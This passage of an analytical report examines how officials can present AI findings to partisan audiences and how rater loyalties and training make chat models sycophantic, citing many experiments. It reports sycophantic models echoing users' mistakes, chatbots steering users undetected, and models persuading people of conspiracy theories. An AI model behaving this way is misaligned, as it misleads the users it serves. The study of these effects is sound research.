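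These results may differ because the experiments covered different subjects. Orchinik and Rand chose political questions on which both sides have reasonable arguments, so a reader who suspects one-sidedness has good reason to be cautious. The other two experiments concerned factual claims that an AI could support with evidence. But the warnings were also worded differently, and the notice in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment did not mention manipulation. To settle the matter, an experiment would have to give the same warning to users of an accurate system and users of a misleading one.

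*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that detailed labels changed how users saw a flattering chatbot but did not reliably make them less susceptible to its advice. A department that tests a warning should therefore measure whether people follow wrong advice less often, as well as whether they rate the system as less trustworthy.

### Stating what experts agree on

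Many climate campaigners tell the public that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports a test of this message on 10,527 people, who on average had underestimated the agreement by 12 percentage points. The message raised their estimates by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. It raised their own belief in climate change by a tenth of a standard deviation or less and had no direct effect on their support for public action.

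The message corrected estimates more among people on the right and people with less trust in climate scientists. Both groups had more to learn from it. This is encouraging, because people in the experiment described earlier readily dismissed invented scientists who disagreed with their side. But the participants in the message study were volunteers, and 68% had university degrees.

*How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) describes a Stanford project that tested common climate messages against one another. Consensus messages may have worked best. According to a summary of *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, most of the ten strategies shifted attitudes by one to four percentage points, and by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans. None reliably increased donations to environmental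 causes, and the consensus message with the largest effect on attitudes reduced donations.

Some critics suspect that participants merely repeat the number they have just read. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reports that people's estimates improve even if every answer at or near 97% is counted as repetition. Kahan, writing for the Cultural Cognition Project, instead questioned whether experimental results carry over to a public debate full of competing messages. The megastudy does not resolve this objection, because its participants also read the messages away from any such debate.

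Researchers also disagree about whether learning about the consensus increases support for action. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) concludes that it does, through small changes in what people believe and how they feel about the issue. An effect that passes through several small changes is likely to be very small, which may be why the 27-country experiment did not detect it directly.

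The strongest evidence that a consensus message can change behaviour comes from vaccination. *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) found that most people in the Czech Republic greatly underestimated doctors' trust in the vaccines. About 90% of doctors trusted them, but the most common guess was 50%. Telling people the true figure raised vaccination by about four percentage points, and the difference lasted for months. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* also reports more favourable attitudes, but in a small and unrepresentative American sample. By contrast, *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports that people who perceive more expert agreement support vaccination more, but found no evidence that the perception causes the support.

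The department cannot announce a consensus on the handgun finding until experts have examined it. If it has convened the split panel of criminologists described earlier, it could report that eight of the ten accepted the finding, including three who had publicly opposed the ban. It should also report that the other two did not accept it.

### Offering a remedy the audience can accept

The geoengineering experiment described earlier tested the effect of offering a congenial remedy. In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues recruited about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Each participant first read one of three news stories. In the first, scientists called for stricter limits on carbon dioxide, in the second they called for investment in geoengineering, and the third was about traffic lights. Everyone then read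 the same article, which said the climate outlook was worse than scientists had thought, and rated its soundness.

After the geoengineering story, hierarchical individualists rated the article 0.17 standard deviations higher than after the story about limits, and egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower. Both shifts were small, and the groups moved closer together partly because egalitarian communitarians thought less of the evidence. The groups were about as divided as people who had read about traffic lights. The geoengineering story therefore avoided the extra division that the story about limits caused, mainly among Americans, but didn't reduce the existing division.

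Kahan and colleagues argue that the comparison with traffic lights matters little in practice, because the public always hears about climate science alongside proposals for dealing with it. They also say the aim should be to remove the hostile associations that drive groups apart when they consider evidence, whatever each group then concludes. An overseer with a well-tested finding may still object to a presentation that makes some people less inclined to believe it.

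Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, makes a more damaging criticism. The news story presented geoengineering as certain to work and as a way to spare businesses and consumers the heavy costs of cutting emissions, which even its advocates do not claim. Skuce cites a US National Academy of Sciences estimate that extracting carbon dioxide from the air, one of the technologies pictured, would cost $400 to $1,000 a tonne. He concludes that the experiment showed the effect of misinformation and provides little evidence about honest communication.

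Two experiments used more balanced descriptions. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, told some of 2,509 Americans about a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and about its risks. On average, this did not change support for cutting emissions. Support rose slightly among people who had been least worried about the climate, but the difference between them and everyone else could be due to chance. *Presenting Balanced Geoengineering Information Has Little Effect on Mitigation Engagement* (2022) describes a test on about 340,000 Facebook users, in which similar information had little or no effect on their interest in an environmental charity. Both experiments measured support for action, so it is still unknown whether a balanced account of geoengineering makes people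 judge climate evidence more fairly.

In the handgun case, the department might mention that the legislature could exempt people who pass a safety course. Doing so would be fair if the department had evidence that the ban would still work with the exemption. Without that evidence, the department would be repeating the mistake Skuce describes.

### Messengers from the audience's own side

In the HPV experiment described earlier, the gap between the groups almost disappeared when experts who shared each group's values argued for the other group's usual position. Real politicians can have a similar effect. In 2021 Pink and colleagues showed 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans an endorsement of the COVID-19 vaccines by prominent Republicans, an endorsement by prominent Democrats, or neutral material. Intentions to get vaccinated were 7.0% higher after the Republican endorsement than after the Democratic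 one, and 5.7% higher than after the neutral material.

Larsen and colleagues then tested whether such an endorsement changes what people do. In October 2021 they spent about $100,000 on YouTube advertisements that showed Donald Trump recommending the vaccine in television interviews. They estimated that the advertisements led to 103 extra vaccinations in the average county, or about 104,000 across the 1,014 counties that received them. The evidence is weak because an increase that large would occur about one time in ten even if the advertisements had no effect.

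Few AI findings will have such a famous supporter. The department might instead find a county sheriff who campaigned against the handgun ban, give him the data and ask what he makes of it. If he decides that the ban worked, he can say so in his own words. The department should also publish his conclusion if he decides that it failed, because his agreement would count as evidence only if he had been free to disagree.

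### Warning people about misleading arguments

Inoculation, or prebunking, tries to protect people from a misleading argument by explaining its flaw before they hear it. *Lessons from COVID-19 for behavioural and communication interventions to enhance vaccine uptake* recommends it for vaccine campaigns. In an experiment that van der Linden and colleagues published in 2017, Americans who read about the climate consensus raised their estimates of it by about 20 percentage points. Among those who also read about a petition that supposedly showed thousands of scientists disagreeing, the gain disappeared. A brief warning that some groups try to mislead the public preserved about a third of the gain. A detailed warning that some of the petition's signatures were fake and few signatories were climate scientists preserved about two thirds.

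In 2023 Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed experiments on games that teach players to spot misinformation. Players became more likely to call any headline false but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Anyone can also use the games' method of warning people in advance. Telling readers that ChatGPT was biased against their party was such a warning, and it made them more resistant to accurate corrections.

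The department should therefore answer the particular argument it expects, rather than warn the public about liars in general. If opponents are likely to point out that assaults rose in the state capital, the department could say so first in its report, then show that assaults rose more in the capitals of similar states without a ban.

### Failed vaccine messages and the backfire effect

Corrections can fail to change what people intend to do. In 2014 Nyhan and colleagues published a test of four messages about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine on 1,759 American parents. One explained that there was no evidence that the vaccine causes autism, another described the dangers of the diseases, a third told the story of a baby who nearly died of measles, and a fourth showed pictures of sick children. None made parents more likely to say they would vaccinate a future child.

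The message about autism convinced some parents that the vaccine does not cause it. But among the parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, the share who were very likely to vaccinate fell from 70% to 45%. These parents may have thought of other objections to replace the one they had lost. Results like this led many people to believe in a "backfire effect", in which a correction strengthens the view it was meant to weaken.

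Later researchers have rarely found a backfire effect. Wood and Porter tested corrections of politicians' claims on 52 topics with more than 10,000 participants, and found that people generally moved towards the facts even when the facts reflected badly on their own side. Guess and Coppock's experiment on the death penalty, described earlier, also found no backlash. In 2021 Nyhan himself concluded that backfire effects are rare and that false beliefs persist for other reasons, such as corrections wearing off while politicians keep repeating the claim.

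An overseer therefore has little reason to withhold a correction for fear of making things worse. But correcting a belief may not change behavior. A parent can accept that a vaccine does not cause autism and still refuse it. The department should also expect to repeat the correction, since the effect of one announcement will probably not last if a governor repeats the charge of bias every week.

### Giving a community the right to refuse

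Sometimes the problem is that people have no say in what follows from a finding. Finland and Sweden have both found sites for permanent stores of spent nuclear fuel, while the United States was unable to open one at Yucca Mountain. In Finland, a store can go ahead only if the local council agrees. Eurajoki's council voted 20 to 7 in favour in 2000, and parliament approved the project the following year.

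When Sweden first looked for a place to store its nuclear waste, it tried to investigate sites that experts had picked, and met protests. In the 1990s the waste company SKB began asking for volunteers. Voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, rejected the idea in referendums, and SKB left. It eventually chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar. The national nuclear waste fund paid for municipalities to hire their own advisers and for environmental groups to examine SKB's work. Critics used the process to argue that the copper canisters for the waste might corrode, and in 2018 an environmental court told the government that it should not approve the store until SKB had resolved those doubts. Östhammar's council agreed to the store in 2020, and the government approved it in 2022.

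These are case histories, and other differences between the countries may explain the outcome. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear power stations, which brought jobs and familiarity, and Nevada had none. Finns and Swedes also tend to trust their governments more than Americans do. Still, the refusals in Storuman and Malå show that communities could say no, which may have made agreement elsewhere more credible.

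The energy regulator in the earlier example could apply this to its AI system's finding that a waste store would add almost nothing to the local cancer risk. The regulator could give the community money to hire its own experts, let them question the system and its data, and promise to leave if the council votes against the store. Residents could then consider the evidence without fearing that accepting it would commit them to the store.

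### Letting people argue with the AI

Conversations with AI have changed beliefs that many psychologists thought were almost immune to evidence. Costello and colleagues asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain why, then had an AI system answer their reasons. In their first experiment, with 1,290 Americans, they varied the conversation to see which features mattered. The table gives the average fall in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

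| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| AI argues with facts and reasons | 10.9 |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its answers as short as it can | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI has instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing evidence made a clear difference. Without evidence, the AI used stories and appeals to emotion, which had little effect. The experiment could detect only large differences, so telling people about the AI's aim might still modestly reduce the AI's effect.

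In a second experiment, with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory and by 1.4 points after one on an unrelated subject. Nearly a quarter of those who had thought their theory more likely true than false came to think it more likely false. A single message that addressed the person's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. A department could therefore get much of the benefit from a written reply that addresses a person's specific reasons.

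These conversations also reduced belief among people who distrusted AI. Costello and colleagues combined the second experiment with two earlier ones, for a total of 2,594 participants. Belief fell more among those who trusted AI, but among those with low trust it still fell by about 10.7 points more than among people who had talked about something else. Among participants who said most of their friends and family shared the theory, the difference was 7.3 points.

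The results for climate and vaccines are more mixed. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite work by Czarnek and colleagues as evidence that AI conversations can bring people closer to the expert consensus on climate change. In 2025 Sehgal and colleagues tested conversations about the HPV vaccine on 930 hesitant parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Parents who talked with a chatbot became 7 to 10 points more willing to vaccinate, on a 100-point scale, than parents who read nothing. But official health leaflets worked at least as well, and their effect was still present 15 days later, when the chatbots' effect had faded. Parents may have needed fewer individual answers than conspiracy believers, whose reasons are more varied and harder for a leaflet to anticipate.

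Human experts can present the finding instead of the AI. Costello and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who thought they were talking with a human expert changed their minds about as much as people who knew they were talking with an AI. After the governor's attack, the department could send criminologists to public meetings to present the evidence and answer questions. They should say openly that an AI system produced the original finding, because opponents would otherwise reveal it.

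### Whether identity makes people unreachable

Facts mattered in the conspiracy experiments, and ChatGPT still had some influence on people who read a warning about its bias. Neither would have happened if people simply refused evidence that threatened their group. Costello and colleagues argue that their results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of this theory. They suspect that many false beliefs survive because believers rarely encounter a good answer to their own reasons.

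But in most of these experiments, participants did not risk their standing with friends by accepting the evidence, because they answered in private and their friends never learned what they had said. Many conspiracy theories also don't signal party loyalty, even when a believer's friends share them. Kahan's account predicts the most resistance where a belief marks a person's side and others can see what the person thinks. A gun owner might privately accept that the ban worked but still deny it at his shooting club, and he would be counted as persuaded in a survey.

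A weaker claim fits the evidence better: identity reduces the weight that people give to a finding without reducing it to nothing. Take the official who began at 20%, or odds of 0.25 to 1, and received a finding that deserved a likelihood ratio of 9. If loyalty makes the official treat it as a ratio of 4, the odds become 1 to 1, a probability of 50% instead of 69%. A second, independent finding, discounted in the same way, raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%:

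0.25 × 4 × 4 = 4

The official takes longer than an impartial reader to accept what the evidence supports, but will accept it if the evidence keeps arriving. Only someone who gives every uncongenial finding a likelihood ratio of 1, treating it as no evidence either way, can never change their mind.

An overseer who watches only the gap between the parties may miss this progress. In the climate megastudy, Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts in the same direction, so both could become better informed while staying about as far apart as before.

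### Where presentation turns into manipulation

A department has to choose how to present a finding, since every report needs wording and a messenger. The choice becomes manipulation when it works by hiding something the audience would want to know, or by persuading people in ways unrelated to whether the finding is true. A department can legitimately choose a sheriff who has examined the data, but not secretly pay him to read a script. The promise of painless geoengineering would also be manipulative, because readers would reconsider once they learned the costs.

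People cannot be relied on to notice when a chatbot is steering them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots promoted particular products. Even when a chatbot actively tried to persuade them, only 22% of people reported any bias or steering. The department therefore has to disclose its own methods. If it offers the public a chatbot that defends the handgun finding, the first screen should state that purpose. The conspiracy experiment suggests that this disclosure would make the chatbot only slightly less persuasive.

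The department may also be tempted to exaggerate its certainty. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that detailed and confident answers generally shifted people's beliefs more, but that overconfidence discouraged them from switching sides. In nearly 10% of trials, participants also misread whether the AI agreed with them. The department should state plainly what the system found, with the level of confidence that the system's record supports. If similar findings have been right nine times in ten, it should report 90% confidence, even if "proven" would sound stronger.

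A high rate of acceptance does not show that a presentation is fair, because AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a 2026 experiment in which language models effectively convinced people to believe conspiracy theories. The department should instead test whether a presentation helps people tell correct findings from incorrect ones. It could recruit volunteers who agree beforehand to see some false findings and learn afterwards which they were. With invented results for two presentations:

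| | Accept correct findings | Accept wrong findings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 50% | 30% |
| Report with a popular messenger | 65% | 45% |
| Report with answers to common objections | 65% | 25% |

The messenger and the answers persuade the same number of people to accept correct findings, but the messenger also leads people to believe more of the system's mistakes. The messenger therefore increases agreement without improving anyone's judgment. The answers increase acceptance only when the finding is right, so the department should prefer them even if a messenger would persuade more people.

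## Keeping raters' loyalties out of the training data

A model can come to favour one group's beliefs without anyone ordering it, because developers train models partly on people's judgments of which answers are better. If most of those people belong to the same camp, they may reward answers that suit it. The justice department's reviewers would then have no unwelcome finding on the handgun ban to override, because the model's report would already suit them. Mixing raters from opposing camps removes much of this bias, but not all. Recent research suggests that raters' preferences are only one reason AI systems tell people what they want to hear.

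### How ratings become answers

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the raters are typically crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, but ChatGPT sometimes asks its users to choose between two responses. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers by predicting how much people would like them. The developer then trains the AI system to write answers that score well, while limiting how much its writing changes.

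Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, and e is about 2.718, then:

chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. The formula leaves open what raters are responding to. To see what group loyalty could do, suppose that two things matter to them, with invented weights:

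score = 1 × truth + 1.5 × congeniality

Truth is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. Congeniality is 1 for the answer that suits the rater's group and 0 for the other. Raters compare "The ban reduced violent crime", which is true in this example, with the false answer "The ban made no difference". For a rater whose party fought the ban, the true answer scores 1 and the false one 1.5, so d is −0.5 and the rater picks the true answer 38% of the time. For a rater whose party passed the ban, the true answer scores 2.5 and the false one 0, so the rater picks the true answer 92% of the time.

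In a panel split evenly between the two parties, the true answer wins about 65% of comparisons. The reward model sees only the pooled choices, so it learns the lead that would produce that share:

ln(0.65 ÷ 0.35) = 0.62

The true answer would have led by 1 if raters had ignored congeniality. It is still ahead, but it has lost more than a third of that lead. Stronger loyalty would shrink the lead further, to about 0.2 if congeniality had a weight of 3. The false answer never overtakes the true one as long as the two camps are equal in size and equally loyal.

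### One-sided panels and tailored models

The last stage of training can turn a small lead into a large one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version in which training multiplies the odds of each answer by e^(β × score), where β measures how hard the developer pushes the model towards high scores. Suppose the model gave the true answer half the time before this training, and β is 4.

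| Raters | Choose the true answer | Learned lead | Trained model gives the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to congeniality | 73% | 1 | 98% |
| Half opponents of the ban, half supporters | 65% | 0.62 | 92% |
| Four fifths opponents | 49% | −0.05 | 45% |
| All opponents | 38% | −0.5 | 12% |
| All supporters | 92% | 2.5 | Over 99% |

When every rater opposes the ban and they prefer the false answer 62% of the time, the trained model gives that answer 88% of the time. A panel of supporters looks ideal on this question, but it would do as badly as the opponents on a true finding that its own party disliked.

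A balanced panel of raters no longer helps if the developer tailors the model to each user. A reward model that is given the user's party can learn each side's preferences separately. Opponents of the ban would then get the true answer 12% of the time and supporters almost always, whereas the untailored model gives it to both 92% of the time.

Chatbots already tailor some answers to users' politics. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to give it statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked it about other subjects. Its answers varied with the politics those statements implied. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) describes a method for adjusting a model's labels for political texts to match each human labeller's ideology. Such adjustment is reasonable for predicting how someone will interpret a speech,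 but not for reporting whether crime fell.

The invented weights exaggerate the loyalty that experiments have found. In the table experiments, people answered correctly about nine percentage points more often when the correct answer suited them. With a truth weight of 1, a congeniality weight of only 0.23 would produce that gap. A model trained on a one-sided panel's ratings would then learn a lead of 0.77 for an unwelcome truth, compared with 0.99 for an evenly split panel.

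Loyalty of that size does more harm when raters can hardly tell which answer is true. If truth had a weight of only 0.1, ratings from a one-sided panel would give the true answer a learned lead of −0.13, and the model would give that answer about 37% of the time. An overseer should therefore worry most about questions that are both partisan and hard for raters to check, as many questions about the effects of a policy are.

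### Whether raters favour their own side

People's politics affect how they label political material. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) examined labels for social media posts about US elections and found that ideology made the most difference to whether people called a post speculation. Conservatives tended to use that label less and "hate speech" more. *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) cites research by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer in which people were more likely to read a sentence as favouring immigration if they believed a left-wing party had written it.

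However, *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found no evidence that crowdworkers misjudged the truth of political statements based on whether they shared the speaker's party. Some of the parties may have been unfamiliar to the workers, leaving them little loyalty to protect. Or loyalty may affect loose labels such as "speculation" more than judgments of whether a statement is true. None of these studies asked people to choose between two AI answers, so they are indirect evidence about reward models.

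Fulay and colleagues found that reward models scored left-wing statements higher than right-wing ones. This was true both of the models they trained on true and false statements and of existing models that developers had trained on ordinary human preferences. Left-leaning raters could have caused the bias in the existing models, but the models trained on factual statements had the same bias without any such raters, so it may come from somewhere else.

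Some ratings may not express an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a preference on the spot or answer without having one. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A developer could therefore balance a panel by party and still get results that depend on which raters were paying attention. Removing raters for inconsistency differs from removing them for disagreeing with the majority, which would also exclude a minority that was right.

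### Sycophancy in early models and in 2026

Even if the raters were balanced, a model can still be sycophantic, telling each user what that user wants to hear. In 2022 Perez and colleagues showed that chat models echoed the views users stated. Sharma and colleagues later found sycophancy in five AI assistants. They also found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for how truthful it was. Many researchers concluded that human feedback was to blame. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because of sycophancy, and Shapira and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI had given too much weight to short-term signals of what users liked. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with a reward signal meant to discourage sycophancy.

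Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 responses that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring response from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Training against these reward models would therefore reinforce many users' errors, even though corrections scored higher on most questions.

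Newer studies find less fault with human raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared the preferred and rejected responses in three large collections of human choices. The preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of the difference came from cases where the user was right and the model should have agreed.

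When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which gathers ratings from five countries to study diverse values, raters favoured the less agreeable response by 2.3 points. Community Alignment's wider mix of raters may explain the difference, but so may its different instructions and questions.

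In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) traced when sycophancy appears by testing three small models whose developers had released a version from every stage of training. Before any training on preferences, the models' scores on three sycophancy tests were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy came from earlier stages, especially the one in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. But other AI systems wrote many of those examples, and human raters had probably influenced those systems, so raters' preferences could have entered indirectly. Larger models may also behave differently.

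Information about the user also matters after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question that invited unwarranted agreement. Such agreement increased in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Models also differ widely without profiles. Of the ten models compared in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most. An overseer can therefore reduce sycophancy by choosing a less sycophantic model or withholding user profiles, without waiting for a developer to collect better ratings.

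### Whether sycophantic advice changes what people do

A sycophantic system does not necessarily push people further towards what they already believe. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had about 1,500 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and whether to support a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either straight away or after talking with a chatbot for a few minutes.

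The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet the conversations brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive such people apart. The likely reason they converged is that the chatbot also told them things they had not considered, since it improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer.

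For some decisions, the same participants talked with a version instructed to be more sycophantic. It did less to bring people together than the ordinary version, but did not clearly drive them apart. Participants found it less useful and enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. These findings offer some reassurance that competition for users will not reward increasingly flattering systems.

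An experiment by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, suggests the opposite. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI flattery?"; Lee, 2026) reports that after one conversation with a sycophantic AI, the experiment's 2,405 participants were more certain they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that AI more and wanted to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the experiment compared a sycophantic AI with one designed to resist sycophancy, so it could not show whether people would have been better off with no AI. The subject matter also differed, and people may want useful advice about an investment but reassurance about a quarrel.

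Party loyalty may be more like the quarrel than the investment, because it involves how people see themselves. Few of the 30 decisions touched on it. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study by Rathje and colleagues in which ordinary models did not change people's attitudes on four divisive political issues, though deliberately sycophantic models sometimes did. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* cites earlier research in which people were most likely to choose fact-checkers who confirmed their views. The finding that people do not want more sycophancy may therefore not hold for beliefs tied to party loyalty.

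### Letting two AI systems argue before a biased judge

One proposal for helping biased raters is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on difficult factual claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 people who accepted the mainstream scientific view of the disease and 34 sceptics. Each judged some claims after a debate and others after talking with a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

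| | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

After a debate, mainstream judges were right 15.2 percentage points more often than after talking with a single adviser. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points and could be due to chance. But debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. Its advantage over a single adviser was larger for mainstream judges because the single adviser misled them more. Debate therefore seems to help people on both sides, at least on this subject. Rahman and colleagues also tested debate on claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so this work doesn't show whether debate helps climate sceptics.

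A judge who is right 70% of the time may be a poor source of training data. If the AI system under review is right 90% of the time, a developer would get more accurate ratings by accepting its answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic case, in which people knew that a model was usually but not always right. Reading arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Rhetoric can also sway judges. In an experiment in which 369 people judged debates about detective stories, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that tricks such as jargon and faulty logic shifted verdicts by 8.6 points towards whichever side used them. Debate is probably most useful for questions on which a developer has reason to doubt the system.

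### Balancing panels and checking sources

A balanced panel is the simplest remedy and, judging by the worked example, it prevents the worst results. The main difficulty is recruitment, because developers would have to ask raters about their politics and find enough people from each camp. Balancing by party may not be enough, because Democrats and Republicans might agree about a nuclear waste store while the people living beside it disagree with both. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend also checking the finished data and giving more weight to cases in which raters should have corrected the user.

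Another approach is to have raters check whether the crime figures support each sentence of the report, without seeing which party the conclusion favours, instead of asking which answer they prefer. In the worked example, if checking doubled the weight of truth to 2, even opponents of the ban would choose the true answer 62% of the time. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people should not rate answers to their own questions, since they may believe the same mistake that the question contains, but nobody has tested whether this would make models less sycophantic. If raters discuss their verdicts, they should probably not reveal their politics. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) reports that open political signalling limits what people gain from moderating content together.

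Checking an answer takes longer than choosing a favourite, and raters may do it badly. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fact-checking and expert labels to stop raters rewarding fluent mistakes. Experts cost more, and a developer who chose raters because they agreed with a few experts could reproduce those experts' shared outlook.

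Source checks can also favour answers that contain little information. "Crime has many causes" would pass any check, while "The ban reduced assaults by 8%" might fail because one figure is wrong. So raters should also record whether the answer addresses the question and includes the facts that experts on each side consider essential.

### Requiring agreement across camps

A developer could reward only answers that people in both camps like. The social network X uses a similar rule for Community Notes, user-written corrections that appear only if people who usually disagree with each other find them helpful. The developer's rule would withhold reward from a false answer that pleased only one camp, but it could also withhold reward from a true answer that one camp disliked.

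Suppose that raters can also choose a vague answer: "Studies of such bans have reached a range of conclusions." It is half as informative as the true answer, so it gets 0.5 for truth, and it mildly suits both camps, so it gets 0.5 for congeniality from each. With the same weights as before, its score is 1.25:

0.5 + (1.5 × 0.5) = 1.25

| Answer | Score from supporters of the ban | Score from opponents | Average | Lower of the two |
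|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 1 |
| False | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Vague | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The true answer ranks higher if the developer averages the scores, but the vague one ranks higher if the developer uses each answer's lower score so that an answer must satisfy both camps. Reward models may add to the problem by rewarding vagueness that the raters never wanted. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and AI judges departed from human preferences about vagueness and jargon more than half the time.

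Agreement between raters from opposing camps is a better test of whether an answer is fair in tone or omits a side's best argument than of whether a factual claim is true. To discourage empty answers, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) multiplies a score for political balance by a score for helpfulness, so a perfectly balanced answer with no useful information would score zero.

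### Rewarding correct outcomes

Some rewards do not depend on anyone's preferences. A developer can reward a model for solving a mathematics problem or for accurately predicting the number of assaults next year. Raters' loyalties cannot change the result, although someone still has to choose the questions and which official figures to use. Few political questions have answers this clear, and forecasts can take years to resolve.

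Training on verifiable answers may also leave sycophancy in other areas unchanged, or even increase it. OLMo 3, one of the three models that Yang and colleagues tested, went through this kind of training after its preference training. Its tendency to agree with users' opinions then rose by 11.7 points, its largest increase at any stage. Developers who want to reduce bias in political findings will probably have to reward accuracy on those findings.

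Whether this remedy encourages vagueness depends on the scoring rule. If a model loses points for wrong answers and gains none for right ones, it does best by never committing to an answer. The squared-error score described earlier, where lower is better, avoids this. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25, while one who answers 90% and is right nine times in ten averages 0.09.

Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing responses that agree with a user's false belief. In the worked example, if all the raters oppose the ban and a user says that it failed, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the false answer's lead and leave the model giving the true answer half the time, as it did before training. The penalty keeps training from making the model less accurate but does not improve its accuracy. The developer also needs an independent standard for deciding which beliefs are false and a way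 to detect implicit agreement.

Developers who replace human raters with AI judges still have to choose what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness. For "social harmony", Claude wrote that the judge should reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Across 20 values chosen as likely to encourage sycophancy, a small model trained to follow the value agreed without justification 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite value. Twenty values chosen at random had mixed effects.

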